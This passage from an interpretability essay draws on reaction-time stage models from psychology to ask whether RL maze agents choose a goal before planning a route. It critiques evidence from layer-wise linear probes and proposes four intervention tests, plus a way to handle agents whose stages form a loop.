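Schweickert and colleagues also define a converse network, which has the same processes and durations but with every arrow reversed. They use it to calculate how much one process can lengthen without affecting another. It also shows why the order of processes cannot be inferred from reaction times. Each path through the original network has a reversed counterpart of the same duration in the converse network. The longest path therefore takes the same time in both, so their predicted reaction times are the same in every condition.

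The processes may not run one after another. *Reading Aloud* explains that a discrete stage finishes its work before passing on the result, whereas in a cascaded system activation flows into the next process as soon as any is available. Cascaded models are therefore not stage models, but Sternberg reports that one of them can produce almost perfectly additive effects. A model in which each response uses one of two alternative pathways can also produce additive effects. If the first pathway handles a fixed share *p* of the trials, the mean reaction time is *p* times the first pathway's mean plus (1 - *p*) times the second's. Two factors that each affect a different pathway then have exactly additive effects on the mean, although neither pathway comes before the other.

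Researchers can sometimes rule out such alternatives by looking at more than the mean reaction time. Roberts and Sternberg compared whole distributions of reaction times in five data sets, and the only model consistent with the data was a stage model that assumed the stages' durations were statistically independent. This comparison would not reveal the order of the stages, because the total of their durations has the same distribution whichever stage comes first.

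Stafford and Gurney (2011), in *Additive factors do not imply discrete processing stages*, argued that additive effects do not even establish separate stages. They simulated the colour-naming task with an existing network model and a standard model of decision-making, and reported that a single-stage model could account for the additive effects. Stafford's 2012 blog post, *It isn't simple to infer cognitive modules from behaviour*, describes building versions with and without discrete stages. Both kinds could produce additive or non-additive effects without a change to their basic design.

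Besides disputing the additivity of the simulated effects, Sternberg argues in his reply that the single-process model is implausible because it requires a paler colour to slow both reading the word and naming the colour. People gave similar results when the word was white and appeared away from the coloured patch, so paleness probably did not affect their reading. This objection is reasonable, but it concerns whether there are two processes, not which comes first.

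### Reading an order from the layers of a network

A neural network's layers run in a fixed order, but they are not necessarily successive stages. In *Process vs. Processor Accounts of Stage Models*, Kersten (2016) similarly warns psychologists not to confuse a stage, which is something a system does during a period of time, with the device that does it. One device may carry out several stages, or each stage may have its own device. A layer is a device in this sense, and could help to plan routes and choose a goal at the same time.

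The thesis on the Heist agent draws a conclusion about which stage comes first from the agent's layers. It uses linear probes to read the agent's current target (one of three keys or the gem) and the direction to move in. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent for each layer, from first to last.

| Probe | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
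| Target | 20.0 | 96.6 | 99.3 | 97.6 | 87.5 | 76.8 | 20.4 |
| Direction | 25.1 | 42.7 | 63.6 | 51.7 | 62.9 | 67.3 | 21.1 |

The author concludes that the network identifies its goal in convolutional layers conv2a to conv4a and works out how to reach it in fully connected layers fc1 and fc2. The target scores fit this reading, since they peak early and then decline.

The direction scores fit less well. The direction score is already 63.6 per cent in conv3a, the layer where the target score peaks. It falls in the next layer, then peaks in fc2, only 3.7 points above its conv3a value. Chance is about 25 per cent, so roughly nine tenths of the peak's gain over chance is already present in conv3a.

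A low probe score does not show that a layer lacks the information. The whole-layer probe on conv1a found the target in only 20.0 per cent of cases, yet several single channels in that layer identified the blue key, the red key or the gem with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Probes also could not read direction in fc3, where the network is producing its move, but the information needed for the move must still be getting through, perhaps in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

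A high target score also does not show that the network has chosen a goal. In ordinary play, the keys still on the board determine which item comes next. A probe could therefore get nearly every target right by detecting which keys are left, even if the network has only perceived those keys and made no choice.

Even if the target were clearly readable before the direction, the agent could still have planned before choosing. In both constructed agents, the direction of the next move depends on the chosen goal. Agent 1 stores "up" for A and "right" for B from the start, but a probe cannot decode its next move until the agent has picked a goal. Agent 1 would therefore show the target first and the direction second, just like Agent 2. The thesis's success in steering the agent from the convolutional layers also doesn't show which stage comes first, because both agents choose a goal before they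 move.

### Four tests of order

Finding the order of the stages requires measurements from partway through the computation. Anderson, Zhang and colleagues point out in *The Discovery of Processing Stages* (2016) that a reaction time gives only the combined duration of all the stages. They therefore used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, to look for stages within individual trials.

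Anderson and Fincham had earlier used brain scans to divide how people solve maths problems into four stages: encoding, planning, solving and responding. Planning took longer when a problem needed a new method, and responding took longer when the answer needed more keystrokes.

But brain signals do not mark the boundaries between stages, so Anderson and colleagues had to assume what a stage looks like in the recordings. Their type of statistical model also allows only one state at a time, so it would divide a trial into successive stages even if two of the processes had overlapped. An experimenter studying a neural network can change the activations at a chosen tick instead of relying on such a model.

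One test is to look, before the agent chooses, for a route to the goal it will reject. In runs where the agent goes to A, Agent 1 also has a route to B, and Agent 2 does not. The maze determines the shortest route to B, so probes of the agent's activations must do better than probes trained on the picture of the maze. A second test is to check whether the agent uses the route it stored. While the agent still favours A, the experimenter could rewrite the stored route to B so that it follows a different corridor, and then swap how much the two goals are worth. Agent 1 would follow the rewritten route to B, while Agent 2 would plan a new one.

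The timing of the choice is harder to establish. If A is worth 10 points and B is worth 1, a probe can predict the choice from the first tick, even if the agent has not made it yet. The test therefore needs mazes where A and B have nearly equal net values and no simple cue predicts the choice.

Another test is to lengthen the route inside the network without changing the maze. The maze should have an open twelve-step corridor to A as well as the six-step ones. The experimenter replaces A's six-step route in the network with the twelve-step one and keeps it there at every tick. In Agent 1, A's net value falls from 7 to 4, and the probability of choosing A falls from 0.881 to 0.269. In Agent 2, the estimate is still six steps, so the probability stays at 0.881, and the agent takes the longer route whenever it picks A.

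The second result would show that the choice does not depend on the stored route, but not that the choice comes first. An agent could plan routes to both goals and then choose by estimated distance, without the routes influencing the choice. Experimenters therefore need to say whether "comes first" means that one stage starts earlier or that its output affects the other.

The first two tests can also disagree if the network chooses whichever route connects first, as the Sokoban network seems to. The routes then determine the choice, but lengthening one after it has connected might have no effect.

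A third test is to change a goal's worth after the agent has chosen a route and measure how long the agent takes to switch. Suppose the planner extends a route by two squares per tick. Once the agent has settled on A, the experimenter holds it still at the junction and raises B's worth enough that either agent should switch. Agent 1 already has B's route, so it only needs to repeat the comparison. Agent 2 has to plan the route, which takes three ticks if B is six squares away and six ticks if B is twelve squares away.

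How the delay grows with distance is more informative than the delay itself. Even Agent 1 might need a few ticks for the new worth to reach the part of the network that compares goals, but that delay should not depend on the length of B's route. In a DRC network, which moves only once every three ticks, the experimenter would need to decode the route after each tick or use long routes. Agent 1 would also behave like Agent 2 if it erased the rejected route after choosing, so this test works best alongside the search for that route.

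The fourth test is to block one stage's output and see whether the other stage still responds to a change in the maze. The experimenter lengthens A's corridors to twelve steps but holds the stored routes at their values from the original maze. Agent 1 still chooses A with probability 0.881, because the longer corridors can affect its choice only through the stored route. Agent 2 chooses A with probability 0.269, because it uses the picture to estimate the distance. The test considers only the choice, since the agent may walk into a wall if it follows the old route.

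The block can also work in the other direction. The experimenter holds the network's signal for the chosen goal at "A" while swapping the worths. The swap would usually make Agent 2 plan a route to B instead of A, but the block prevents this. Agent 1 stores both routes with or without the block.

| Test | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decode B's route before the agent picks A | Present | Absent |
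| Lengthen A's stored route, with the maze unchanged | P(A) falls to 0.269 | P(A) stays at 0.881 |
| Raise B's worth late | Delay does not depend on B's distance | Delay grows with B's distance |
| Lengthen A's corridors, with stored routes held | P(A) stays at 0.881 | P(A) falls to 0.269 |
| Swap the worths, with the choice held at A | Both routes stay, as they would without the block | A's route stays, where B's would usually replace it |

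These tests need the same controls as the crossed test, including random edits and edits of several strengths. Backup copies are a particular problem for the fourth test. If Agent 1 kept a second copy of each route and we held only one copy fixed, the other could still change the choice, and Agent 1 would look like Agent 2.

### When the stages form a loop

Some agents would match Agent 1 in some tests and Agent 2 in others. For example, a third agent could start by using straight-line distance to estimate how far away each goal is. It then compares the goals, plans a route to the one that looks best, replaces that goal's estimate with the route's actual length, and compares the goals again. It stops when it already has a route to the goal that looks best.

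Suppose goal A is worth 10 points and looks four steps away, while goal B is worth 8 and looks six steps away. With a penalty of 0.5 points per step, A leads by 8 to 5, so the agent plans a route to A. That route turns out to take twelve steps, which reduces A's net value to 4. B now leads, so the agent plans a route to B, confirms that it takes six steps, and goes there. The agent planned the route to A because it initially preferred A, and the length of that route then changed its choice of goal.

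At the original junction, where both goals are six steps away and the guesses are correct, this agent never plans a route to B, so it resembles Agent 2 in the first test. It also resembles Agent 2 in the third test, because it returns to the planner when B's worth rises late. When A's stored route is lengthened, the agent turns to B, as Agent 1 usually would. In the fourth test, both blocks have an effect because each stage influences the other.

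The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied has the connections for such a loop, because its last layer feeds back into its first. The first layer at tick 2 runs after the last layer at tick 1, so a layer's position does not show when a computation happened. The network also selects between directions while its routes are still growing, so the selection at one tick affects the routes at the next.

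In his reply to Stafford and Gurney, Sternberg rejects a claim he attributes to Broadbent and Coltheart, that a process organised in stages cannot involve feedback. His example is a reader who first perceives a letter in a word and then revises that perception using the other letters. One stage follows the other, but the same mechanism might carry out both. Two boxes in a diagram of the steps in time might therefore correspond to one box, with an arrow back to itself, in a diagram of the mechanism.

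Drawing each tick separately turns a loop into a sequence that alternates between comparison and planning. Influence then runs only from earlier ticks to later ones. It still makes little sense to say that valuation comes before planning in general, since each comparison after the first follows one round of planning and precedes another. Comparison does come first in the first round, but that comparison may have little effect on the final choice.

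An experimenter who finds a loop should report the influence in each direction, tick by tick. To measure it, they can edit the routes at one tick and record the change in the log-odds of choosing A at later ticks, then edit the worths and record the change in the decoded routes. Suppose lengthening A's route lowered the log-odds by 3 up to tick 6 and had no effect afterwards, while changes of worth redirected the planner until tick 9. The choice would then stop depending on the routes three ticks before the planner stopped responding to worth.

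The pattern may also differ between mazes. The third agent plans one route when its first guess is good and two or more when it is not, so an average over all mazes would describe neither case well. The report should therefore give the share of mazes that show each pattern. The order of mental operations can change in people too. Ehrenstein and colleagues (1997), cited by Schweickert and colleagues, reported that instructions control the order in which people search their memory and do mental arithmetic.

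Language models add a longer loop, because a model such as GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning and then takes it as input. It might name a goal, describe an obstacle on the way, and then name a different goal. The experimenter would need to repeat the tests at several points in the text, because a goal named early may not be the model's final choice.
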